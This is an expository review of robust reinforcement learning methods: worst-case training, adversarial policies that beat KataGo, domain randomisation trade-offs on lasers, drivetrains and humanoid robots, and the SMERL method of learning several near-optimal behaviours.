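RACER has the higher average on each task, but pole-balancing is effectively a tie and the Hopper scores vary too much to show a difference. The designer also has to specify what counts as danger for each robot.

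IWOCS, a method from Zouitine and colleagues, alternates between training a policy and searching for its worst environment, rather than doing both at once. It first solves the nominal environment with ordinary reinforcement learning. It then searches for the fixed environment in which the resulting policy does worst, solves that one separately, and adds it to a list. In each state, the next policy takes the action whose lowest estimated return across the list is highest. The process repeats until the search finds no environment where the policy's return is below its estimated worst case. IWOCS was competitive with leading robust methods on standard simulated robots. Its guarantee depends on the search finding the true worst case, which is a hard optimisation problem.

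Choosing the adversary's strength is also difficult, because the right strength differs from place to place. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge, where a severe disturbance that an agent could recover from in an open field makes crossing impossible. The agent should learn to take a slightly longer way round if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, the attack there has to be weak enough for the agent to cross. In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, the standard worst-case algorithm produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal.

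A *reward-preserving attack* adjusts its strength to the situation. Let Q be the best return achievable after taking a given action in a given state. The attack must satisfy

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\left(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\right)$$

where Q_worst is the value under the strongest permitted attack and α is a number between 0 and 1. If an action is worth 10 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, an α of 0.6 means that a return of at least 6 must remain achievable. Ordinary worst-case training corresponds to an α of 0, and training without attacks to an α of 1.

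In the forest, if the attacks go right up to this limit, trying A first is worth −1 + 11α and taking C is worth 6. The agent therefore takes C when α is below about 0.64 and tries A first when it is above. This lets the designer decide how much nominal performance to give up for a better worst case, instead of accepting the trade-off implied by the uncertainty set.

Schott and colleagues tested the idea on HalfCheetah with disturbed observations. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength performed well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. Reward-preserving training with an α of 0.6 gave higher returns than random strengths at every level of disturbance, including none. The test covered one simulated robot with three training runs per setting and did not change the dynamics. A neural network has to estimate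 the Q values during training, so the protection holds only approximately.

### Hardening Go programs

Adversarial training relies on the assumption that fixing the failures an adversary finds will also protect against those it has not found. The board game Go is a good test of this assumption because the rules never change, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

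In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo had enough time to play at a superhuman level, although amateur players could beat the adversary. Its main tactic was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and people learned to beat KataGo with the same tactic.

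Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions based on the ring attack to its training. A new adversary beat the updated program in 91% of games.
- The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Another new adversary then won 81% of games.
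- They trained a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

The first two defences helped against the attacks used in training. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring tactic, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of it without learning to judge rings correctly in general. This is a more serious failure than missing an entirely new tactic. The nine-round defence also closely resembles the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues, so it is evidence against the hope that a few rounds of such training will eliminate the failures.

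A broader search might supply more varied training examples. Samvelyan's MADRID searches for many different failures instead of the single worst one. For TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, it divided the pitch into 160 regions and searched for high-regret situations with the ball in each region. The failures it found included mistakes with the offside rule.

Adversarial training may still help against ordinary variation, despite the Go results. A Go adversary can play thousands of games against a fixed program and choose every move to exploit its weaknesses, whereas ordinary changes, such as an icy floor, are not chosen to make a robot fail. A policy can therefore have many undiscovered failures and still rarely meet one by accident. Pinto and colleagues' tests with altered mass and friction were closer to ordinary variation, and adversarial training improved performance in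 them.

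## The view that training perturbations often cannot be made or chosen

Domain randomisation and adversarial training both require someone to change the training environment. Kumar and colleagues object that it may be impossible to make the changes, that nobody may know which changes to make, and that training on them may lower performance in the nominal environment. Each objection needs its own evidence, because a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, a perfect simulator would let an engineer change anything, but it would not help the engineer choose which changes to make.

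Kumar and colleagues state these problems without working through a real case. They ran their experiments in a physics simulator, where they could add obstacles, pushes and motor failures at will. Engineers who control lasers, car drivetrains and walking robots provide better evidence.

### Environments that nobody can change

Domain randomisation is close to impossible on a real high-power laser. Capuano and colleagues randomised B, the distortion in the laser's amplifier, by changing a number in a simulator. In the real laser, B depends on the intensity of the pulses passing through the amplifier's crystals. Operators can influence it only indirectly, so they couldn't give it a new random value at the start of each episode.

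Even ordinary training would be impractical on this laser. The policies trained for 200,000 steps, each of which would use at least one burst on the real system. Capuano and colleagues already see a heavy burden in the roughly 100 bursts that conventional optimisation can need. Trial and error could also damage the equipment. The policy shapes the pulse by heating and cooling the ends of an optical fibre, and abrupt temperature changes may break the fibre. The team therefore let the policy move each setting by at most 10% of its range per step.

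Walking robots are easier to perturb, but people cannot do it often enough for training. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested policies on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They fitted different feet that added 3 kg to each leg, mounted extra batteries on the body, and had the robot walk over a soft gym mat. These changes were feasible for a handful of tests, but training took about 983 million time steps. At the robot's 125 steps per second, that would be 91 days of continuous walking, or about 393,000 episodes of 20 seconds each. Someone would have to change the feet or move the mat between episodes, and pick up the robot whenever it fell.

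If the policy has to learn from a fixed log, there is no environment to change. A log recorded on dry floors contains no data on how the robot would have moved on wet ones. Closed software also makes an environment hard to change, but the Atari researchers got around this, first by editing the console's memory and later by rewriting the games.

#### Building a simulator instead

Advocates of randomised training reply that engineers can measure the real system, reproduce it in a simulator and make the changes there. This often works. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) describes a policy for reducing vibration in a car's drivetrain, where the gears have backlash, a small gap between the teeth that briefly stops them from transmitting force. The researchers trained it in a simulator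 with randomised physical parameters because exploratory actions on the hardware could have been unsafe and collecting enough data would have been expensive. The policy then worked on a physical test bench in several hardware configurations without further tuning.

Creating varied training terrain can take a lot of engineering work. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to ride mountain-bike trails. They wrote a program that combines features such as roots, rocks, drops and jumps into trails, and used it to generate 1,000 random stretches of terrain with more than 46 km of track. For a separate set of stunts, they scanned real ramps and stairs with a handheld camera and laser scanner, assembled the scans into virtual courses, and marked the path by hand. They note that the shapes and hand-made markings strongly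 influenced the robot's behaviour. After training, the robot raced all sections of a kilometre-long trail at an average of 3.26 m/s. They have also released their simulation tools, which may reduce the work for other teams.

A simulator may not allow the necessary changes either. Cha and colleagues point out that many simulators don't expose every physical parameter. The softness of contact between foot and ground, for instance, often can't be changed during training. Simulators may also use simplified motor models that leave out some kinds of friction, and randomising the parameters of such a model can't reproduce the missing friction.

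*Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (2024) warns that transfer may fail completely if the simulator is too inaccurate. The study trained an agent directly on a physical experiment, aligning a laser beam with an optical fibre. This is rare in optics, where most agents learn in simulation. The study shows that some hardware tasks are safe and quick enough to learn without a simulator, but it doesn't help with the much more powerful laser.

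### Choosing what to vary

Even when a simulator exposes every relevant parameter, someone has to decide which ones to vary and by how much. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that there is no clear guidance for this choice. Checking a choice by running the policy on the real system can also be dangerous.

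The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with five levels each give

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

or about 9.8 million combinations, and an eleventh factor raises this to 49 million. The humanoid's 393,000 episodes could cover at most 4% of the 9.8 million.

This count makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because a policy does not have to train on every combination. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm policy with 95 randomized parameters, which at five levels each would have more than 10⁶⁶ combinations, and the policy still worked on the real arm. With ten factors at five levels each, any particular combination of three values appears in about one of every 125 random episodes, or about 3,100 times in 393,000 episodes. A failure that depends on three factors would appear often enough for the policy to learn from it. A failure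 that requires specific values of all ten would probably never appear, so the exponential growth matters most when many factors interact.

Setting the ranges is also difficult. If an engineer has a 95% chance of making each of ten ranges wide enough to include the real value, and errors in different ranges are independent, the chance that all ten are wide enough is only about 60%.

#### Values and factors outside the training range

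*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence about what happens when the ranges are too narrow. It used six simulated control tasks and varied two or three physical parameters in each, such as the pole's length and mass in a balancing task. Each task had a default version, one with moderate random variation, and one with more extreme values of the same parameters.

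PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the default version, and in 71% when trained and tested on moderate variation. Its combined success rate on tests outside the training conditions was 48%. For the one-legged Hopper, the corresponding rates fell more steeply, from 86% to 40% to 10%.

These figures don't measure precisely how far the benefits of randomised training extend. Two of the three tests in the combined measure used policies trained on the default version alone. Packer and colleagues also set the ranges so that default-trained policies would struggle with moderate variation and fail with extreme variation, which partly determined the size of the drop. But all the tests varied familiar parameters, and a change in something training never varied could be harder still.

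Cha and colleagues tested such a change. They trained humanoid policies with randomised friction, masses, motor properties and delays, then made the joints springy in a different simulator, which they had not varied in training. The table compares the average forward speed of these policies with that of two alternatives, one trained with random forces and one with a new method that uses random neural networks. Speeds are in metres per second, and the commanded speed was 0.8.

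| Training | Unmodified joints | High joint damping and friction | Springy joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random neural networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Robustness to the randomised parameters did not carry over to springy joints. This is limited evidence about domain randomisation in general, because the randomised policies reached only about half of the commanded speed even with unmodified joints. Better-tuned policies might have lost less performance.

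#### Perturbing the effects instead of the causes

The random-network method responds to the problem of unknown factors by not listing them. Cha and colleagues observed that, for a robot's motion, changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding extra torque, or turning force, at the joints. In simplified form, they write the robot's motion as

$$M\ddot{q} + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s; \xi)$$

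The left side uses the nominal values for the robot's inertia, the effects of its speed, gravity and contact with the ground. The right side contains the motors' torque and a correction that depends on the robot's state s and the changed parameters ξ. For example, if a leg is heavier than nominal, the correction is the torque that would make the nominal leg move as the heavier one does. Domain randomisation can produce only some of the possible corrections, because the engineer can vary only the parameters in the simulator's equations.

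They therefore replaced the correction with the output of a small neural network. Its weights are set randomly at the start of each episode, and it isn't trained to imitate a particular fault. The policy has to keep the robot walking whatever the network does, which prepares it for many kinds of disturbances. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, because otherwise the policy doesn't learn to walk properly.

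On the physical robot, the policies trained with domain randomisation all fell on the gym mat, and some of those trained with random forces also failed. The policies trained with random networks always crossed it. Like the pushes that Pinto and colleagues used, these disturbances can represent physical differences that nobody anticipated, but not a repainted object or a new goal. The designer still has to limit their size. Cha and colleagues capped them at 50 newton-metres per joint and 80 newtons on the body.

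#### Automating the ranges

Another reply is to let an algorithm set the ranges. Automatic domain randomisation widens them as the policy improves, and offline fitting estimates them from recordings. Both work only on parameters that someone has already listed, so they can reduce errors in the ranges but can't add a missing parameter.

Danesh and colleagues propose a way to judge whether the randomisation is sufficient without trying the policy on the real system. It requires some recorded data from that system and uses several *critics*, networks that estimate future reward:

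1. Train the policy and critics on data from the unmodified simulator. At the same time, use data from a slightly randomised simulator to push the critics' estimates apart in unfamiliar conditions.
2. Apply the critics to the recorded data and measure how much they disagree.
3. If the disagreement is above a threshold, widen the randomisation, add the earlier randomised data to the ordinary training data, and repeat. Otherwise, treat the policy as ready for use.

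Strong disagreement indicates that the recordings don't resemble the conditions in which the critics learned to make good estimates. If the disagreement persists no matter how wide the ranges are, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping and re-examining both the randomisation and the recordings. The method can show that a factor may be missing, but not which one. Agreement is only indirect evidence of safety, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong estimate.

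Researchers who train a policy without perturbations must still choose some for testing. Kumar and colleagues set two of SMERL's parameters, the weight given to variety and the amount of return a solution may give up, by testing several values on a simulated runner with an obstacle in its way. They then used the same values in all the experiments on simulated robots. The tests with pushes and motor failures still involved new kinds of change, but the obstacle tests on that runner were less independent of the tuning. Kumar and colleagues also used the obstacle to tune the adversarial method they compared with SMERL, so the overlap did not favour SMERL alone.

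### What variation costs in the nominal environment

In the forest with three routes, training on a perturbation can lower nominal performance. Suppose a fallen tree blocks route A in a fraction p of training episodes and never blocks B. As before, a policy that tries A first and goes back to take B if A is blocked averages 10 − 11p. Going straight to B now always earns 9. Once p is above 1/11 (about 9%), training therefore settles on B, and the policy earns 1 point less than it could whenever A is open.

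This is the right choice if trees really fall that often. But designers have a reason to exaggerate rare events, since a policy may not learn to handle something it rarely encounters. If a tree blocks A in 20% of training episodes but only 2% of real crossings, the trained policy takes B and earns 9, while trying A first would earn 9.78 on average in real use.

Memory can reduce this loss if the tree stays in place for several crossings, because the policy discovers the tree only once and takes B from then on. Over n crossings, trying A first is better when p is below n/(n + 10), which is 9% for one crossing, 23% for three and 50% for ten.

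#### Measured effects of widening the ranges

Some variation in training often improves performance near nominal conditions, but performance suffers when the ranges become too wide. The most systematic evidence is the July 2026 comparison by Hamed and colleagues, which covered 18 simulated control tasks and the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, the last of which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They trained each algorithm on each task without randomisation and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges, giving 270 combinations. The narrowest set multiplied masses by 0.85 to 1.15 and joint damping by 0.7 to 1.5. The widest used 0.5 to 1.8 for mass and 0.3 to 3 for damping.

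They tested every combination in the same 15 environments close to nominal conditions, and in another 15 further away. Near nominal conditions, the narrowest randomisation often beat training without any, but widening it could reduce the gain. The best width varied with the task and the algorithm, and none of the three algorithms consistently handled randomisation better than the others.

This supports Kumar and colleagues' point that badly chosen perturbations can reduce performance, but not the stronger claim that perturbations generally do. The comparison may understate how much wide ranges reduce performance, because Hamed and colleagues reported the best training run for each setting. If wide ranges make some runs fail, reporting only the best run hides those failures. The near-nominal environments also included masses up to 15% away from the original values, so the tests did not measure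 the performance loss under exactly nominal conditions.

Packer and colleagues had noticed the same kind of benefit in 2018. Policies trained on moderate variation sometimes did better in the default environment than policies trained there, apparently because the variation made training more stable.

Cha and colleagues compared three sets of ranges on their simulated humanoid. The last column gives the error in forward speed under nominal conditions, where lower is better.

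| Ranges | Mass of body parts (× nominal) | Motor strength | Communication delay | Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 |
| Tuned | 0.6–1.4 | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 |

The wide ranges increased the error by 32% compared with the tuned ones. The narrow ranges did even worse, probably because Cha and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another. Even the "nominal" test therefore included differences between the simulators, which the narrow ranges may not have prepared the policies for. Errors in sideways speed and turning were similar for all three sets of ranges.

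The laser results are harder to interpret, and they don't settle whether randomising B over a wider range hurt performance. Randomising B between 1.5 and 2.5 lowered the average intensity when the policy had no memory. But at a B of 2.08, randomising it between 1 and 3 raised the average slightly, from 83.8% to 84.9% of the theoretical maximum. Capuano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the wider range hurt performance. Their success rates support this, since only half of the ten test episodes reached 80% of the maximum. However, another of their tables gives 82% as the lowest intensity in ten episodes under the same conditions.

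#### Reducing the cost

Memory helped with the laser, at least when training also used the true value of B, but it can make learning harder. In Packer and colleagues' default environments, PPO's success rate was 78% with an ordinary network and 27% with a recurrent one. The recurrent network failed to learn most of the tasks even without variation, so the problem was in training rather than in adapting to new conditions.

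Extra computation can also offset part of the drawback, at least in simulation. Kumar and colleagues gave the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues five times as many training steps as ordinary SAC, because the method needed more data to match SAC in the nominal environment. This is practical on tasks where SAC trains in 1.5 to 6 hours on one graphics card, but would be harder for a policy that already takes weeks to train.

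Yonezawa and colleagues note that wide randomisation can make training unstable and produce overly cautious policies. More data and a larger network could help in principle, but the processors in cars have little memory, so the network may not fit.

Their solution is to leave most of the work to a conventional controller. Engineers design it from a nominal model of the drivetrain, and the learned policy adds a correction:

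$$u = u_{\text{conventional}} + u_{\text{learned}}$$

The conventional controller performs reasonably well from the first training episode, so the policy only has to learn to compensate for backlash and for differences between the model and the real drivetrain. Yonezawa and colleagues also set a fixed limit on the size of the correction, so they can calculate in advance how far it could disturb the system. In simulations with several training runs, performance varied less with the combination than with either the conventional controller or domain randomisation alone.

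This eases the conflict between robustness and nominal performance only where engineers already have a usable model and a controller that stabilises the modelled system. They have both for a drivetrain, but not for a game like Breakout played from screen images.

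## The view that one task should be solved in many ways: the SMERL method

Even when nobody can change the training environment, or knows which changes to make, an agent can learn several ways of doing its task there. SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning) trains an agent to produce different behaviours that all do well in the training environment. If the environment later changes, the agent tries each behaviour once and keeps the one that works best.

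An agent trained in the ordinary way to cross a forest, for example, has no reason to learn the second-best route. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a reward for varied behavior and a rule that keeps the agent from neglecting the task to collect that reward.

### A reward for being recognisable

A single neural network produces the whole repertoire. It takes an extra input z, called a *latent variable*, which is a whole number from 1 to 5 in the main experiments. The training program draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end, so z selects one of five behaviours.

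The network could simply ignore this switch. To prevent that, SMERL borrows a reward from DIAYN, a method for learning skills without any task reward, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). A second network, the *discriminator*, receives the state that the agent has reached and estimates how likely each value of z is. The agent's extra reward is

$$\tilde r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

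where q(z | s) is the discriminator's probability for the correct value, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that value in the first place, here 1/5. If the state reveals nothing about z, the discriminator can only answer 0.2 and the reward is zero. If the discriminator is certain and right, the reward is log 5, or about 1.61. If it gives the correct value a probability of only 5%, the reward is −1.39. Each behaviour therefore earns most in states that the other behaviours don't visit.

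Training the discriminator to predict correctly also raises the agent's reward. The two networks therefore cooperate, unlike the robot and adversary in adversarial training, and Eysenbach and colleagues argue that this avoids much of the instability of adversarial training. They base the reward on states rather than actions because some differences in action have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup that doesn't move. They also keep p(z) fixed, because an earlier method that learned these probabilities soon sampled only a handful of skills.

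When an agent learns skills without a task reward, many of them are useless for a given task. With DIAYN, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, but also to do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to walk along many curved paths, but not in a straight line.

The discriminator can also distinguish two skills that visit only slightly different states, even if the difference does not matter. DIAYN counters this by making each skill act as randomly as it can, so the skills must visit well-separated states to remain distinguishable.

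### Variety only near the optimum

SMERL looks for the most varied set of behaviours that all perform nearly as well as the best policy:

$$\max\; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_M(\pi_z) \ge R_M(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z$$

Here τ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and π* is the optimal policy in the nominal environment M. The mutual information I(τ; z) measures how much can be inferred about z from the trajectory. The designer chooses ε, the most that a behaviour's return may fall below that of π*.

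The algorithm approximates this by switching the extra reward on and off. In each episode, the agent trains on

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = \begin{cases} r + \alpha\,\tilde r & \text{if the episode's return is at least } R_M(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r is the task reward and α sets the weight of the extra reward. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary SAC agent in the nominal environment, and use its return as the estimate of the optimum.
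2. Draw a value of z and run one episode with the behaviour it selects.
3. Compare the episode's return with the threshold to decide whether its states earn the extra reward.
4. Update the policy with SAC, and train the discriminator to predict z from the states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training converges.
6. In a changed environment, run each behaviour for one episode and keep the one with the highest return.

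Step 1 requires the task to be solved before SMERL can start, as a reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues pointed out. The estimate also affects what SMERL learns. If the ordinary agent finds only a poor solution, "near-optimal" means close to that solution. If the threshold is higher than SMERL can reach, the extra reward never switches on and nothing trains the network to use z. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) also trained SAC first when it used SMERL for comparison, but it replaced the fixed list of behaviours with a continuous range.

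Another reviewer asked how the comparison works when episodes start in different states, since some starts may allow a higher return. In replies that NeurIPS published with the paper, Kumar and colleagues explained that they compared each SMERL episode with the SAC agent's average return over starting states. Starting states varied little in their experiments, but they acknowledged that other environments might need separate estimates for different starting regions.

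In the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 and ε to 10% of the SAC agent's return, so a behaviour above the threshold can earn up to about 16 points per step for being recognisable. In the half-cheetah task, whose reward is the negative distance to a goal, the best behaviour loses only about 0.14 points per step. Once a behaviour passes the threshold, training therefore strongly favours variety over return until the return falls back to the threshold.

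### The forest with a repertoire

In the forest with three routes, the best return is 10. With an ε of 2, a behaviour must earn at least 8 in the nominal forest. SMERL can therefore keep route A, which earns 10, and route B, which earns 9, but not route C, which earns 6.

Suppose z has two values and each behaviour follows one route without turning back. The table shows what happens after a tree falls and stays in place.

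| | No tree | A blocked | B blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of A | 10 | Fails | 10 | Fails |
| Trial of B | 9 | 9 | Fails | Fails |
| Each later crossing | 10 | 9 | 10 | Fails |
| Always taking C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If one route is blocked, the agent fails one trial and then switches to the other. After that, it earns 9 or 10 per crossing, more than the 6 it would earn with the worst-case choice, C. If trees block both routes, none of the agent's behaviours work, although C is still open.

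The failed trial is worthwhile only if enough crossings follow. Suppose A is blocked and an episode lasts up to 40 steps. A behaviour that stays at the tree loses 40 points in its trial, and the repertoire overtakes C on the 17th crossing, counting the trials. If someone can end the trial as soon as the agent reaches the tree, the behaviour loses only 5 points and the repertoire is ahead from the fifth crossing.

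Raising ε to 4 would let SMERL keep C, but z would need a third value and the agent would need another trial. Adding a third value without raising ε would not help. The third behaviour might follow A but step to the side and back, which takes 12 steps and earns 8. The discriminator could recognise the detour, but the same tree would block both versions of A.

### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues start from a goal that resembles the robust methods. They want the set of policies Π̄ that does best in the least favourable test environment, if the agent can use the best policy in the set each time:

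$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\; \min_{M' \in S_{\text{test}}}\; \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi}\; R_{M'}(\pi)$$

The submitted paper summed the returns across the test environments instead of taking the minimum. A reviewer noted that a sum could hide complete failure in one environment, and Kumar and colleagues called the sum a typo and corrected it.

The agent can't optimise this directly because it never trains in the test environments. The theory therefore connects a set of environments to a set of policies that the agent can find in training.

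The *MDP robustness set* contains every environment M′ whose optimal policy meets two conditions. In the training environment, the policy's return must be within ε of the best possible. The policy must also follow the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in both environments. The forest with a tree across A qualifies when ε is 2, because its optimal policy takes B straight away, earns 9 in the nominal forest and follows the same path in both.

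The *policy robustness set* contains every deterministic policy that comes within ε of the best return in training. Four propositions link the two sets:

- **Proposition 1.** The optimal policy for every environment in the MDP robustness set belongs to the policy robustness set. This follows directly from the definitions.
- **Proposition 2.** Every policy in the policy robustness set is optimal in some environment in the MDP robustness set. The paper's proof changes the dynamics to make the policy optimal. A simpler way is to keep the dynamics and penalise every action that the policy would not take.
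- **Proposition 3.** Finding the best set of policies for the MDP robustness set is equivalent to finding a set that can reproduce the trajectories of every near-optimal policy in the training environment.
- **Proposition 4.** If z has at least as many values as there are policies in the policy robustness set, SMERL's objective produces the same set of policies.

Together, these results imply that an agent that has learned every near-optimal policy has an optimal policy for every environment that meets the two conditions. It can learn these policies without seeing any of those environments.

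The assumption that z has enough values is demanding. An agent that must go ten steps right and ten steps up on an open grid has 184,756 equally short routes, whereas the main experiments used five behaviours. In their replies to the reviewers, Kumar and colleagues agreed that the number of near-optimal policies is large, and that a guarantee for a smaller set of policies would need further assumptions about how smoothly environments vary. They promised such an analysis for the final paper. In its appendix, they write that the analysis would need a measure of distance between trajectories, but they give no guarantee.

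The proof of Proposition 4 is also short and covers only environments without randomness. A related paper, *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), proves that skill learning based on mutual information does not produce an optimal skill for every possible reward. Its analysis covers learning without a task reward, so it does not contradict Proposition 4, but it shows that a set of distinguishable behaviours can leave out useful ones.

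The algorithm departs from the theory by rewarding the agent for single states that reveal z, instead of whole trajectories. Kumar and colleagues justify this by calling the sum of I(s; z) over an episode's states a lower bound on I(τ; z), which is not true in general. With five equally likely values of z, I(τ; z) can't exceed 1.61, but the sum over 500 steps can reach about 805. The average over the states is a valid lower bound. When episodes have a fixed length, maximising the sum also maximises the average, so the algorithm doesn't need to change.

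*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) notes that objectives that reward single states penalise an agent for exploring states that already lead to success, which makes it harder to find other solutions that pass through them. For example, if every good route through a forest crossed the same bridge, the discriminator would give little or no reward on the bridge. An agent can still learn distinct skills that share some states. In a test by Eysenbach and colleagues, DIAYN's skills shared a hallway and separated in the room beyond it, because the later rewards made up for the low reward in the hallway.

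### Tests on simulated robots

Kumar and colleagues first trained SMERL to move a point across a square arena. The six behaviours it learned took different paths to the goal, while nearly all of ordinary SAC's paths were straight.

The main experiments used three simulated bodies. The half-cheetah had to reach a goal 3 units away, and Walker2d and Hopper had to move forward at a target speed. After training in the unmodified environment, each robot faced three kinds of change in separate tests:

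- an obstacle of varying height in its way
- a force on one joint, from the 10th to the 15th time step
- the failure of some motors, starting at the 10th time step and lasting up to 100 steps.

SMERL had five behaviours and tried each one once. Kumar and colleagues then ran the selected behaviour five more times and averaged the returns. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

*One Solution Is Not All You Need* compares SMERL with ordinary SAC, with a SAC network that has the same five-way switch but no reward for using it, and with the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues. To test whether SMERL needs its threshold, it also includes SAC+DIAYN, which always adds the discriminator reward to the task reward.

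SMERL matched or outperformed both versions of SAC on all three robots and all three kinds of change. It had an advantage even when the changes were small. When they were large, every method failed in most of the tests.

The other comparisons were more mixed. SAC+DIAYN did better than SMERL when Walker2d's motors failed and, to some degree, when Walker2d faced an obstacle. In the remaining tests, it did about as well as SMERL or worse. Adversarial training beat single-policy SAC when robots faced forces or motor failures, but did worse when they faced obstacles. This may be because the adversary applied forces in training but never put anything in the robot's path.

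The comparison between SMERL and five-behaviour SAC is the fairest test of whether variety helps, because both got five trials, while single-policy SAC and the adversarial method each had only one policy to use. Five-behaviour SAC, which has no reward for variety, still beat single-policy SAC in every test except the half-cheetah with an obstacle, so part of SMERL's lead over the single-policy methods may come from picking the best of five. The experiments also used only three seeds, and the shaded bands in the paper's graphs extend half a standard deviation either way, which makes differences look clearer than full standard deviations would.

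#### Whether the agent really switches

A reviewer raised the possibility that one behaviour always did best, which would make the others unnecessary, and Kumar and colleagues published the returns of all five behaviours from a single training run. The table covers the half-cheetah with a force on one joint. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Best |
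|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 5 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 5 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 | 1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 | 3 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1,758.8 | −913.9 | 3 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 | 2 |

Policy 5 was the best without any force, but policy 1 lost about half as much as policy 5 at a force of 300, and policy 3 lost less than half as much at 500. At 900, all the policies scored about the same, and none did much better than a robot that never moved, which would score about −1,500.

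Policy 3 also shows that the algorithm does not strictly enforce its constraint. Without any force, the policy scored −133.1, which is far more than 10% worse than policy 5, so the constraint should have excluded the behaviour that helped most at a force of 500. That score may partly be due to chance, because policy 3 scored −79.1 with a low obstacle in its way, and an obstacle is unlikely to have made the task easier.

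Hopper fits the theory better. In training, the returns of all five of its behaviours were within 8% of the best. Under the strongest force in the published results, the behaviour that did best in training dropped from a return of 663.9 to 191.0, while another still achieved 635.2. Choosing among the behaviours therefore preserved about 96% of the best training return.

In the obstacle tests, how much the repertoire helped varied between runs. In the final paper's half-cheetah run, policy 5 was best at every obstacle height and lost almost nothing, so the repertoire added little. The replies to the reviewers contain figures from another run, with four behaviours, in which the repertoire did help. The behaviour that was best without an obstacle fell from −72.2 to −653.2 at a height of 0.3, and two others did even worse, but the fourth stayed at −86.1.

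### Changes that affect every behaviour

A reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues suspected that the test environments suited the method. The reviewer doubted that policies that were near-optimal in training would remain so in more realistic problems, and asked what SMERL offered over domain randomisation or adversarial training. The experiments answer only part of this question, because none of the comparison methods trained on randomised environments.

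In their reply, Kumar and colleagues agreed that the assumption will not hold everywhere. They expected it to hold when a change is local, affecting only a few nearby states, and another good path exists. Their examples include a robot that meets a few new obstacles and a recommendation system in which a few items change. The reviewer welcomed the explanation but kept the score unchanged, citing the method's limited applicability and novelty.

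Unlike a local change, ice over a whole floor makes every step slide a little. No walking policy then moves the robot exactly as it did in training, so the second condition of the MDP robustness set fails. The theory does not cover such a floor, even if the agent has learned every near-optimal way of walking.

Kumar and colleagues say that small perturbations satisfy the same condition. That is reasonable for a low obstacle, because a jump that clears it follows the same trajectory when the obstacle is absent. But a force on a joint moves the body whatever the policy does, so the trajectories can match only approximately. The theory therefore does not cover SMERL's success under moderate forces. One possible explanation is that some ways of walking are more stable than others, and a varied repertoire is more likely to include a stable one.

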